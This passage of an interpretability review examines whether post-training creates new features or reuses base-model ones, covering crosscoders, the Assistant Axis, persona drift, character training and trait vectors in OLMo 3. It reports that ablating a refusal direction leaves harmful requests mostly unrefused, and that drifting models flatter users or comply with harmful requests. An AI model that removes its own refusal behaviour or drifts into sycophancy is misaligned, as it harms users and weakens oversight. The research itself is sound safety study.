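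These ratios combine how strong a concept is with how often it occurs. Suppose a latent is active on 100 tokens, and the base reconstruction contains the same concept at the same strength on 60 of them. The reconstruction ratio is 0.6, so the latent fails.

### Limiting the number of active latents

The second crosscoder used a rule called *BatchTopK*, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of tokens, here an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. This rule replaces the penalty on strength and length, so training no longer pushes a base vector of length 0.2 towards zero. It also discourages splitting a concept into two latents, because wherever both models represent the concept, the two latents take up two of the 100 places, while a shared latent would take up one.

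Minder and colleagues compared the two rules on five pairs of models. They counted a latent as falsely exclusive if its ratio was above 0.6.

| Models compared | Exclusive latents under L1 | False | Exclusive latents under BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
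| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The last row is consistent with a result in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), where SFT produced many features found only in the trained model and reinforcement learning produced few. But that comparison relies on the relative-norm score, so a test like Latent Scaling would be needed to show whether the SFT features are new.

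The figure of 134 for Gemma isn't a count of its new features either, because BatchTopK keeps the bias towards shared latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described. When researchers tried to remove this bias by giving each model its own limit, they got more chat-only latents, but Latent Decoupling also increased and the number of genuine chat-only latents didn't rise.

The number of genuine candidates also depends heavily on the cut-off the researcher picks. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative-norm scores, 301 had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the 3,176 L1 latents. With a limit of 0.4, the counts were 979 and 201. BatchTopK finds more genuine candidates at any cut-off.

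Training the crosscoder again might also produce a different list of chat-only features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. With 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were the same across runs. Autoencoders with a TopK rule were less stable than those with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose didn't test crosscoders, but their result is a reason to trust a recurring theme, such as refusal, more than any single latent.

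### What the surviving latents represent

Minder and colleagues describe 15 of Gemma's 134 chat-only latents in detail. Five of these concern refusal. One is active on "How to build a bomb?" but not on "Why are men so evil?", and another does the reverse. A third responds to sensitive content in general, a fourth to harmful content in the user's message, and the fifth is active after the model has refused.

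Most of the other latents concern the user's request. Some are for requests to summarise, rewrite or give details, and some are for the length of the answer wanted. Others are active when the user states something false, when the request leaves out necessary information, when the model can't know the answer (such as today's gold price), and after jokes.

Only one of the 15 features is plainly about the Assistant as a character. It activates on personal questions to the model, reaching 57.1 on "When were you scared?" compared with 15.7 on "When are people scared?". The evidence that this feature is new is also among the weakest for the 134, because its reconstruction ratio is 0.43 and only three others have a higher ratio.

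The L1 crosscoder had a similar latent for questions about Gemma's identity and opinions, which passed both tests. It also had a latent for ethical questions that call for a balanced answer. This latent did not pass both tests. Its reconstruction ratio was 0.59, so the base model probably represents much of the same content. None of the latents described represents kindness, honesty or a political position. The refusal latents come closest to values, but they detect a kind of request, which someone with quite different values could also detect.

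Steering confirmed that some of these latents affect the chat model's replies. The researchers added the bomb latent while the model read "How do I make cheese?". The model said it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety precautions. The latent for stereotypes, at five times its maximum observed strength, made it warn against generalising about groups of people. In both cases the model then discussed cheese-making.

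A broader test measured how much of the difference between the two models the latents account for. The researchers took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the contribution of chosen latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the *chat* model. On 512 conversations, they compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the chat model's own, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

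Using all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole replies and 78% over nine tokens near the start. The researchers split the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK latents into two halves by relative-norm score. On the early tokens, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half, as one would expect if many of that crosscoder's scores were artefacts.

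The crosscoder still misses a lot. Over whole replies, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. The missing part could contain features of character that the crosscoder did not learn as latents.

The chat template also complicates the question, because about 40% of the chat-only latents were active mostly on its markers. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on those markers alone closed at least as much of the gap between the two models as the higher-scoring half of the latents did. The activations would probably differ on the markers anyway, since only the chat model has learned to use the template. A latent that is active only on a marker may therefore be a new place to store information that the base model already represents.

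Layer 13 could also be the wrong place to look for identity. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, replaced the layers of Gemma's base model with those of its chat model a few at a time. The hybrid began to follow instructions once they had replaced half the layers. Early hybrids answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI" when asked who had trained them. The correct answer, Google's Gemma, appeared only after replacement reached layers 20 to 25.

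Dumas and colleagues suggest that the chat layers represented only "a chatbot", and the base layers turned that into the best-known chatbot in the pretraining data. If so, Gemma already had part of its concept of a chatbot before post-training, which favours selection, and it learned its own name later, in deeper layers.

### A dictionary for the difference

Dumas and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder trained only on the difference between the two models' activations:

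$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

The difference autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap over whole replies, while its error closed only 30%. The crosscoder's reconstruction closed about 60%. Size doesn't explain the improvement, since a version of the difference autoencoder with 2,304 latents still closed 82%. The difference autoencoder also found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and they were easy to interpret.

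An autoencoder trained on the difference between the two models' activations is probably the better tool for describing what post-training changed, but it is no better at showing whether a feature is new. A difference of 0.8 could come from post-training strengthening an existing concept from 0.2 to 1.0 or adding a new one at 0.8, and the autoencoder gets the same input in both cases. Latent Scaling can distinguish them if the base model represents the existing concept on the same tokens.

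Dumas and colleagues found the opposite limitation when they trained an autoencoder on the chat model alone and used Latent Scaling to identify the chat-specific latents. This autoencoder has one latent for a concept wherever it occurs, so it is hard to detect when the chat model reuses a concept in new contexts. They note that a crosscoder creates a chat-specific latent in those cases. Some of the 134 latents therefore probably represent reused concepts.

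### Describing the chat model with the base model's dictionary

In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues tested the selection view's prediction about base-model dictionaries on six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 dictionary entries on the base models' activations on web text. Running the base models on chatbot conversations instead raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%, so post-training reduced the dictionary's accuracy less than the change of text did.

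The base model's dictionary captures part of what is specific to the chat model, so similarity between the two models' activations doesn't fully explain why it transfers. Galichin and colleagues tested this on the 13 to 17% of tokens where the activations differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, the dictionary's error was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the distance between the two models' activations. But the models often used different entries. Of every 100 entries active in one model, 18 to 67 were also active in the other. Galichin and colleagues call this *feature drift*, meaning that the features remain but training changes when they are active.

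Earlier results on a larger model were more compatible with new features. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) replaced activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a dictionary's reconstructions. A dictionary trained on the base model harmed the chat model's predictions hardly more than one trained on the chat model, but it left noticeably more variance unexplained. The researchers guessed that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and also adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token.

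Dictionaries trained on a base model transfer less well to the chat model in the last layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text rather than writing from left to right. Base dictionaries worked well on its instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested, but not at the deepest. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a dictionary from the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B-Base explained only half the variance in the chat model. The Gemma hybrids also acquired the right name in the last layers, so these may be a better place to look for new features than the middle layers.

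Good reconstruction has another weakness as evidence, which is that a dictionary can reconstruct a new direction by combining old entries. In the two-dimensional toy model, a dictionary with entries for (1, 0) and (0, 1) can express the new direction (0.7, 0.7) as a weighted sum of the two. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and Galichin and colleagues' dictionary has 65,536 directions to combine, so a new feature could appear as an odd assortment of old entries. The overlap between active entries would be low in that case too.

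Galichin and colleagues ran a stronger test, on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the chat model's refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, then tried to rebuild it from the 64 base-dictionary entries that had become most active on harmful requests. The rebuilt direction had a cosine of 0.51 with the original. This is far above the roughly 0.17 typical of 64 random directions, but it leaves about three-quarters of the original's squared length unexplained ($1 - 0.51^2 = 0.74$).

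Removing the rebuilt direction from the chat model's activations nevertheless reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the real direction did. The rebuilt direction has a cosine of only 0.51 with the real one, so removing it leaves 86% of the real direction's length in place. The part of the real direction that old features can express therefore seems to be the part that matters most for refusing.

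Adding the rebuilt direction to harmless requests worked less well, producing refusals about half the time. A direction rebuilt from the 64 entries most active on harmful requests in the *base* model almost never produced refusals. Only five entries were on both lists. The base model had the features that refusal in the chat model depends on, but it mostly didn't use them on harmful requests.

### What "new" can mean

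These results and the crosscoder's refusal latents come from the same pair of models, two layers apart, and the two findings are compatible. Post-training could make a group of the base model's existing features active together at the end of a dangerous request. A crosscoder would then learn a chat-only latent, because the base model has nothing like that combination on those tokens. A dictionary trained on the base model would represent the same activity as a set of existing features that are active where they usually aren't.

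Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a novel latent from an existing one whose activation pattern has shifted. Latent Scaling doesn't help with this, since it only measures the base model on tokens where the latent is active. It can also make an existing concept look new. It tests for the chat model's vector in the base model's activations, so a concept that the base model stores along another direction would get a ratio near zero. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that model-exclusive features are hypotheses that need further validation, even when found with the improved crosscoders.

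Dividing latents into "new" and "old" also hides differences of degree. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) sorts the features that two models share into those that training preserves, amplifies, weakens or redirects. A concept with strength 0.2 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model has been amplified. It would count as new under a test that requires a base-to-chat ratio below 0.3, but not under one that requires a ratio below 0.2.

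Amplification can still produce new behaviour. If the later layers respond to a concept only when its strength exceeds 0.5, and post-training raises it past that threshold, the chat model will act on the concept even though the base model never did. A user would see a new disposition, although a dictionary would show the same direction with a larger value. This is consistent with both the selection view and the modest version of the creation view. The strict version of the creation view requires a direction that the base model doesn't use for anything.

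To test whether a chat-only latent is new, researchers could run the base model over a large sample of pretraining text and find the passages where its activations extend furthest along the latent's vector. If those passages share a clear theme, the direction is old, even though the crosscoder labels the latent chat-only. If they have nothing in common, and steering the base model along the vector has no coherent effect either, the evidence for a new feature would be much stronger than any reported for Gemma so far.

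## Whether the Assistant is a new direction or a place on an old one

Gemma's chat-only latents mostly concern the user's request, so they reveal little about the Assistant, the character who answers it. If the selection view is right, the Assistant should lie within the range of characters the base model already has, but if the creation view is right, it should lie outside that range, along a direction that other characters don't use. Testing these predictions requires a map of the characters a model can play, which *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides for the chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

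### A map of 275 characters

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. They gave each role five system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. Under each prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 replies per role.

A judge model then sorted the replies by whether the role-playing model fully played the role, showed traits of it but still identified itself as an AI, or refused or ignored it. The researchers discarded the last kind and treated full and partial performances of each role separately. If a role had at least ten replies of one kind, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens in those replies to get a *role vector*, $\mathbf{r}_i$. A role such as robot could therefore have two vectors.

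Computing a persona vector involves subtracting the trait's opposite, but a ghost has no obvious opposite. Lu and colleagues instead subtracted the average of all the role vectors, $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most:

$$\mathbf{u}_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert = 1} \sum_i \big(\mathbf{u} \cdot (\mathbf{r}_i - \bar{\mathbf{r}})\big)^2$$

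The second component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to $\mathbf{u}_1$, and so on. Four components captured 70% of the variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Each would have captured much less if the characters differed in hundreds of unrelated ways. On ordinary chat replies, the map's components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations, and the rest probably reflects topic and syntax.

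The first component was much the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and bohemians were at one end, and evaluators, analysts and consultants were at the other. Any two models' orderings of the roles had a correlation above 0.92. Later components were less consistent across models. The second ran from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager, in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic roles in Gemma.

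### Where the default Assistant lies

To locate the default Assistant, the researchers asked the same questions with no system prompt, or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". They averaged the activations and scored the result on each component, with the lowest-scoring role at 0 and the highest-scoring role at 1. The default Assistant was 0.03 from one end of the scale on the first component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end on the next nine. It is therefore extreme among the roles on the first component and fairly average on the others.

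The analysis did not use the default's position to choose the components, so the method did not guarantee the result. But the partial performances, in which the model still called itself an AI, may have influenced it. Gemma had 448 vectors from 275 roles, so at least 173 of them came from partial performances. The first component may partly separate those replies from the ones that stayed in character.

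Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis itself by a simple subtraction:

$$\mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{default}} - \bar{\mathbf{r}}^{\text{full}}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{default}}$ is the average activation on default replies and $\bar{\mathbf{r}}^{\text{full}}$ is the average of the fully played roles. Because the axis points from the average role to the default, the default must score higher along it. The axis also had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer of each model, which is more informative.

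A cosine of 0.71 is a strong resemblance, but the Assistant could still differ from the average role in a new direction. As in the toy model, the cosine would also be 0.71 if the Assistant were as far from the average role along a new direction as along the first component. Some of the distance along the new direction could be trivial, since the default replies followed a prompt with no role in it.

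Steering showed that the axis affects how chat models behave. When Qwen was prompted to play an economist and asked where it came from, it named Alibaba. When it was also steered away from the Assistant, it described being born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose in all three models.

In Llama 3.1 70B, however, the default Assistant was not at either end of the first component, the main line of variation. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the subtraction for other models. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *The Assistant Axis* no longer describes the axis as the leading component.

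### Two experiments on base models

Gemma 2 27B has a public base version, so Lu and colleagues repeated the mapping on it. They ran the base model on replies the chat model had written while playing the roles, and computed role vectors from the base model's activations. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's, and the default Assistant's replies again lay at one end of the first component.

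Each role's vector also had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the same role's vector in the chat model. But if the researchers compared the vectors before subtracting the average, whatever all the replies had in common could push the similarity close to 1 even for two different roles.

The matching components are good evidence that the base model can tell these characters apart in nearly the same ways as the chat model. They are weaker evidence about the characters the base model would write, because both models read the same text, in which the chat model had written the roles. If the chat model writes all its fantastical roles in one florid style, the contrast between florid and plain prose will probably be the main difference between roles for any model that reads the text.

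In the other experiment, Lu and colleagues computed the axis in the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times each at every steering strength. When they were steered towards the Assistant, more speakers in the completions had supportive or professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and far fewer had a spiritual or religious purpose. More speakers also called themselves friendly, kind or helpful.

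Pushing a base model along the axis had a coherent effect, which suggests that the axis is not entirely new. But the axis came from the chat model, so it could combine an old part, which the base model uses to represent helpful people, with a new part that has no effect in the base model. Steering would then work only through the old part, much as Galichin and colleagues' results suggest for refusal.

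The researchers recomputed the components in one base model, using the chat model's text, and steered two base models with axes from their chat versions. Neither experiment extracted an axis from a base model's own behaviour. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, described these results more strongly in its summary, writing that they had extracted the Assistant Axis from base models as well as chat models and that the axes "looked very similar".

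To do that, researchers could give the base model story openings like those Moskvoretskii and colleagues wrote about Alex, and have it write the characters itself. Some openings would introduce a helpful AI system, and others hermits, bards and analysts. The difference between the AI system's average activation and the other characters' would be the base model's own axis. If that axis closely matched the chat model's and steered the chat model about as well, the case for an old direction would be much stronger.

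### What post-training seems to add

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the base model and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. The steered base models did sound more like therapists than chatbots. However, none of the ten categories the researchers used to classify a speaker's purpose covered AI systems. They chose the categories after summarising the completions, so chatbots were probably rare, but a small increase in them would have been hard to see. An opening such as "My job is to" also makes a human answer more likely.

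Post-training could have attached an existing concept of a chatbot to whoever speaks in the assistant's turn, rather than creating a new one. The Gemma hybrids that called themselves ChatGPT suggest this possibility.

This identity partly persists when the chat model plays someone else. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the default Assistant in Gemma 3 4B with four role-played characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories that the model wrote. A feature that represents being a language model from Google was active in 11% to 68% of the role-play samples, depending on the role, but in at most about 2% of the stories. Another feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for each role.

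On this evidence, a chat model playing a janitor keeps part of the Assistant and adds the janitor's style and subject matter, mostly in later layers, rather than simply moving from the Assistant's place to the janitor's. Some of what it keeps may have more to do with answering a user than with the Assistant's character, since a kind teacher would also comfort an upset student. That explanation works less well when the model plays a dog and a feature for being Google's language model is active. Danilov and colleagues studied only chat models, so their results can't show when these features formed.

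The Assistant also seems to serve as a reference point for other characters. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence news summaries as 22 characters, from a librarian to a dragon. The model then played each character in turn and judged whether it had written each summary. For the characters furthest from the Assistant, such as the pirate and the dragon, the best predictor of a "yes" was

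$$\Delta H_A(g; e) = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_g) - H_e(\text{text}_g),$$

where $g$ is the character who wrote the text, $e$ is the one judging it, and $H$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next token. A pirate tends to claim a text if the model is less uncertain when it reads the text as a pirate than when it reads it as the Assistant. G. replaced the Assistant in this formula with each of the 22 other characters. For seven of the eight most distant judges, the Assistant was among the three best reference points, and no other character did as well overall.

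The evidence is correlational, and the Assistant was a poor reference point for characters close to it, such as the professor. Still, Llama 3.1 70B is the model in which the first component did not single out the Assistant. A character can apparently have a special role in a model without being at the end of the model's main line of variation.

Two other results suggest that post-training adds things that don't fit on a map of characters. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models recognise when they are reading their own output and become much more certain of the next token when they are. Base models do not, perhaps because nothing in pretraining encourages this. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) extends the coin-flip test that Marks and colleagues described. Most of the post-trained cases tested showed a bias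 towards harmless outcomes even while the model was predicting the user's words. Learning about users from safety training should have made the model expect more harmful requests, so the bias more likely comes from the Assistant.

### A loose tether

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model to the Assistant's region but "only loosely tethers" it there. They tested this in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Three other models played users who wanted coding help, writing help, emotional support or a philosophical discussion about AI. For each subject, the researchers ran 100 conversations with each pairing of chat model and simulated user, and tracked the average position of the replies along the axis.

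Coding conversations stayed near the Assistant's end. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved away from it in all three models, although Llama moved further in the philosophical ones. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, perhaps because users asked for particular creative voices. In one conversation, a user insisted that something more than pattern matching was going on inside Qwen. Qwen hedged at first but ended up calling the user a pioneer, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried.

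The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest message, although "drift" suggests a gradual slide. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it moved from the previous reply. The movement is also reversible. When prompted to act as a broker of inside information, Qwen started far from the Assistant, then returned to its usual range after several requests for ordinary explanations. It had complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the runs.

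Danilov and colleagues found a feature that may help explain this movement. It is active when the model speaks as an immersed character, and it appeared in 4% of default Assistant samples but 23% when the user expressed stress. In follow-up conversations, Gemma 3 4B entered this mode at once, while Llama 3.1 8B reached it over several turns.

Distance from the Assistant makes harmful replies more likely but doesn't determine them. When Lu and colleagues had models play a role and then asked a harmful question, the position of the first reply along the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon complied more often, so the axis measures how much a character resembles the Assistant rather than how kind it is. Holding activations within their normal range along the axis reduced harmful replies.

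Coding may keep a model in its Assistant persona less reliably than these short conversations suggest. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *ContextEcho* that the helpful programming persona of frontier models does not last through hours of debugging code with tools. Lu and colleagues tested three smaller models, none of which was using step-by-step reasoning.

### Training a character on purpose

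Developers can train a model to hold its persona more firmly. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* defines character training as post-training that builds traits, values and manner into the weights, to create "a stable base persona underneath every conversation". Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training*. They trained the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to have each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones.

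For each character, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered prompts while following these statements, and the model being trained answered the same prompts without them. The researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. The trained model then generated 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, which the researchers used for SFT.

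Maiya and colleagues tested how well the characters persisted by telling the models to drop any role-play and answer as their true selves. They then used a classifier to predict the intended character from each reply. Models given a character only through a system prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Characters produced by steering persisted well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. On average, the trained characters were the most recognisable.

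In a harder test, the original chat model wrote an ordinary first reply, and the character-trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect recognition, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. With the DPO stage alone, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, so the self-written training data seems to have made the characters considerably more stable.

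The models' choices also became more alike after training for the loving character. When prompts let the three original models adopt either of two traits, their rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After the training, the average correlation was 0.87.

All of this evidence is behavioural. Maiya and colleagues compared their training with activation steering, but they didn't measure where the trained characters lie in activation space. The training may have moved the default character along an existing direction, added a new direction, or made the model less responsive to instructions to change character. Researchers could test whether the retrained model drifts less from its default character internally by replaying Lu and colleagues' therapy-like conversations with the original and retrained models and tracking each model's activations along an axis computed separately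 for that model.

The tests also don't show whether a trained character holds up better than the ordinary Assistant. They compared the trained character with prompting, steering and partial training, and the "Tell me more" test lasted one turn, while Lu and colleagues' conversations ran for up to 15.

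## When trait directions form and which training stage changes them

Maiya and colleagues' results don't show whether training for a new character reuses directions that the model already had. One way to find out is to extract the same trait's vector repeatedly while a model trains. Most developers publish only finished models, but the Allen Institute for AI also released checkpoints of OLMo 3, which are copies of its weights saved throughout pretraining and after each stage of post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter model's checkpoints to track the vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour. They conclude that these directions form very early in pretraining and that post-training "only tunes" the volume of a persona that is already there.

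### Extracting a vector from a half-trained model

The researchers used 17 checkpoints, most of them from early in pretraining. The first came after 4.2 billion tokens and the last after 6.1 trillion. Each checkpoint continued the unfinished third-person texts about Alex, which the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro had adapted from prompts that Chen and colleagues wrote for chat models. The impolite Alex "has zero patience for social niceties", while the polite Alex takes great care over other people's feelings.

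Each trait had 20 situations and five pairs of descriptions. Filtering the continuations for the trait and for coherence matters most at the early checkpoints, where the output is often nonsense that would obscure the trait in the averages. Two people checked GPT-4.1-mini's grades on pairs of texts with very different scores, and each agreed with the grades about 91% of the time.

Scaling each push to the length of the steered model's activations is also important here, because that length changes a lot during pretraining. The researchers tested the steering on 20 new situations, with ten continuations of each, and measured

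$$\Delta = \text{trait score with steering} - \text{trait score without steering},$$

where both scores run from 0 to 100.

The first two checkpoints gave no usable vectors, because the texts were incoherent or didn't show the trait. Steering with the evil, sycophancy and impoliteness vectors from the third checkpoint, about 0.22% of the way through pretraining, raised the trait scores by 9.7, 12.1 and 16.9 points respectively. At the next checkpoint, the researchers gave the model the opening "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business". Without steering, the model wrote that Alex would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector, it wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them".

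Humour took longer to form. Its first vector appeared at 21 billion tokens, with an effect of about one point that could easily be chance, and the effect was only 5.3 points at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest this is because malice is simple and common online, whereas humour takes skills that the base model is still learning.

The directions may have formed before the 0.22% mark, since this method works only once a model can write readable text. Having the first checkpoints read text written by a later checkpoint could reveal earlier directions. The scores after the onset are noisy. The sycophancy vector's effect was 7.2 points at 210 billion tokens, 42.5 at 415 billion and 16.2 at the end, so the early onset is better established than any later trend.

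### How far the early directions move

The earliest vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, which is far above chance but still an angle of about 73 degrees. The similarity then rises steadily, with the largest changes early on. The choice of judge probably doesn't explain the low starting value, because replacing GPT-4.1-mini with another model gave almost the same vectors, with cosines of at least 0.93.

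Some of this movement may have little to do with the traits. All of a model's representations shift early in training, and a cosine can't distinguish a change in how the model represents evil from a general rearrangement of its activation space. It would help to know how far a neutral direction, such as past versus present tense, moves over the same period.

The content of the texts did change, though. The researchers sorted the evil texts using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, revenge for wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Harm for pleasure became more common early in pretraining. Sycophantic texts became less evasive about views that deserved a challenge.

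A second model, the multilingual Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results. Its earliest public checkpoint, taken after 210 billion tokens (1.4% of pretraining), already had working vectors for evil and impoliteness. The directions moved less after that than in OLMo 3, as expected given the later starting point. Harm for pleasure also became more common, but evasiveness did not decline, and humour was easier to steer.

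### Steering chat models with vectors from the base model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then used the base-model vectors to steer three later versions of OLMo 3: the model after SFT, the model after DPO, and the finished chat model after RLVR. They prompted these models in chat format. In the table, the first number in each pair is the effect of the model's own vector, and the second is the effect of the vector from the end of pretraining.

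| Trait | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 16.5 | 32.3 / 24.0 | 17.2 / 12.6 | 19.4 / 11.3 |
| Sycophantic | 16.2 | 41.5 / 9.8 | 26.1 / 7.7 | 20.1 / 7.1 |
| Impolite | 38.1 | 2.5 / 20.0 | 17.8 / 10.3 | 20.6 / 9.6 |
| Humorous | 5.3 | 23.3 / 6.4 | 11.0 / 3.2 | 8.6 / 1.2 |

The final base vectors raised every trait at every stage, and none of these effects is likely to be chance. Vectors from early in pretraining were much less effective. The first evil vector raised the finished chat model's score by 0.09 points out of 100, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. The first impoliteness vector with a detectable effect on that model came from about halfway through pretraining. The difference was smaller for sycophancy, where the earliest vector had an effect of 4.7 points and the last had an effect of 7.1. A usable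 direction forms early, but for most traits, one that works on the chat model takes much longer to develop.

With each model's own vector, SFT weakened only the effect for impoliteness and strengthened the effects for the other three traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think those three rose because vectors are easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. The three effects then fell at DPO, and RLVR made little further difference. The researchers therefore attribute most of the suppression to DPO. They suggest that SFT teaches a polite style and that DPO is the first stage to penalise harmful content.

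The base vectors allow a cleaner test of DPO, because the vector, layer, steering strength and prompt format all stay the same. All 15 base vectors for evil and all 15 for impoliteness had less effect after DPO, and the last vector for each trait lost about half its effect. But 13 of the 15 base vectors for sycophancy had slightly more effect after DPO. Sycophancy's apparent suppression shows up mainly when the researchers steer each model with its own vector.

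It is also doubtful that SFT suppressed impoliteness. The SFT model hardly reacted to its own vector, but the base model's vector made it 20 points ruder, so it could still be rude. The base vector was applied more strongly and at a later layer (0.75 of the activation's length at layer 20, compared with 0.5 at layer 16), which may explain the difference. The SFT model may also have written too little rude text to give a good vector, having just been trained on polite demonstrations. After DPO, the effect of the model's own vector rose to 17.8, which would be odd if SFT had weakened the model's response to rudeness.

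The Apertus results can't confirm the role of DPO, because the researchers tested only one post-trained version of the model. They report less suppression than in OLMo 3, except for evil, but they also steered the chat model much harder than the base model. For impoliteness, the steering strength was 0.7 of the activation's length in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. The result for evil is more convincing, because the earliest evil vector raised the score by 10.9 points in the checkpoint it came from but by only 2.6 in the chat model, even though the steering there was three times as strong.

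### Why a working vector may not be the model's own

If post-training only weakened a trait direction's effect on the model's text, the chat model would represent the trait along the same direction as the base model. Steering with the base model's vector shows that the chat model still responds to that direction, but not that its own direction for the trait is unchanged. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compare directions only within pretraining, and their appendices report no cosine similarity between a base model's vector and a chat model's.

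The table gives a rough hint. Let $\hat{\mathbf{b}}$ be the base model's direction and $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ the chat model's own, both with length 1. A push of size $c\mu$ along $\hat{\mathbf{b}}$ moves the activation along $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ by

$$c\mu\,(\hat{\mathbf{b}} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{w}}) = c\mu \cos\theta.$$

If only this part of the push mattered, and the effect grew in proportion to it, the base vector's effect divided by the chat vector's would equal the cosine between the two vectors. For the finished chat model, this ratio is 0.58 for evil, 0.35 for sycophancy and 0.13 for humour. It would be 1 for every trait if only the vectors' strength had changed. The settings for impoliteness differed too much to compare.

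These ratios are poor estimates of the cosine, however. The final base model's evil vectors from descriptions and from stories have a cosine below 0.5. Yet on description prompts, the story vector raised the score by 7.7 points, compared with 11.2 for the description vector, a ratio of 0.69. On dialogue prompts, the story vector raised the score more than the dialogue vector did, by 25.5 points compared with 18.8. A base vector could therefore steer a chat model well despite pointing in a rather different direction. The ratio can also underestimate the cosine, because weak steering may have no effect. The switch from stories about Alex to chat replies could also change a vector even if post-training had not changed the trait.

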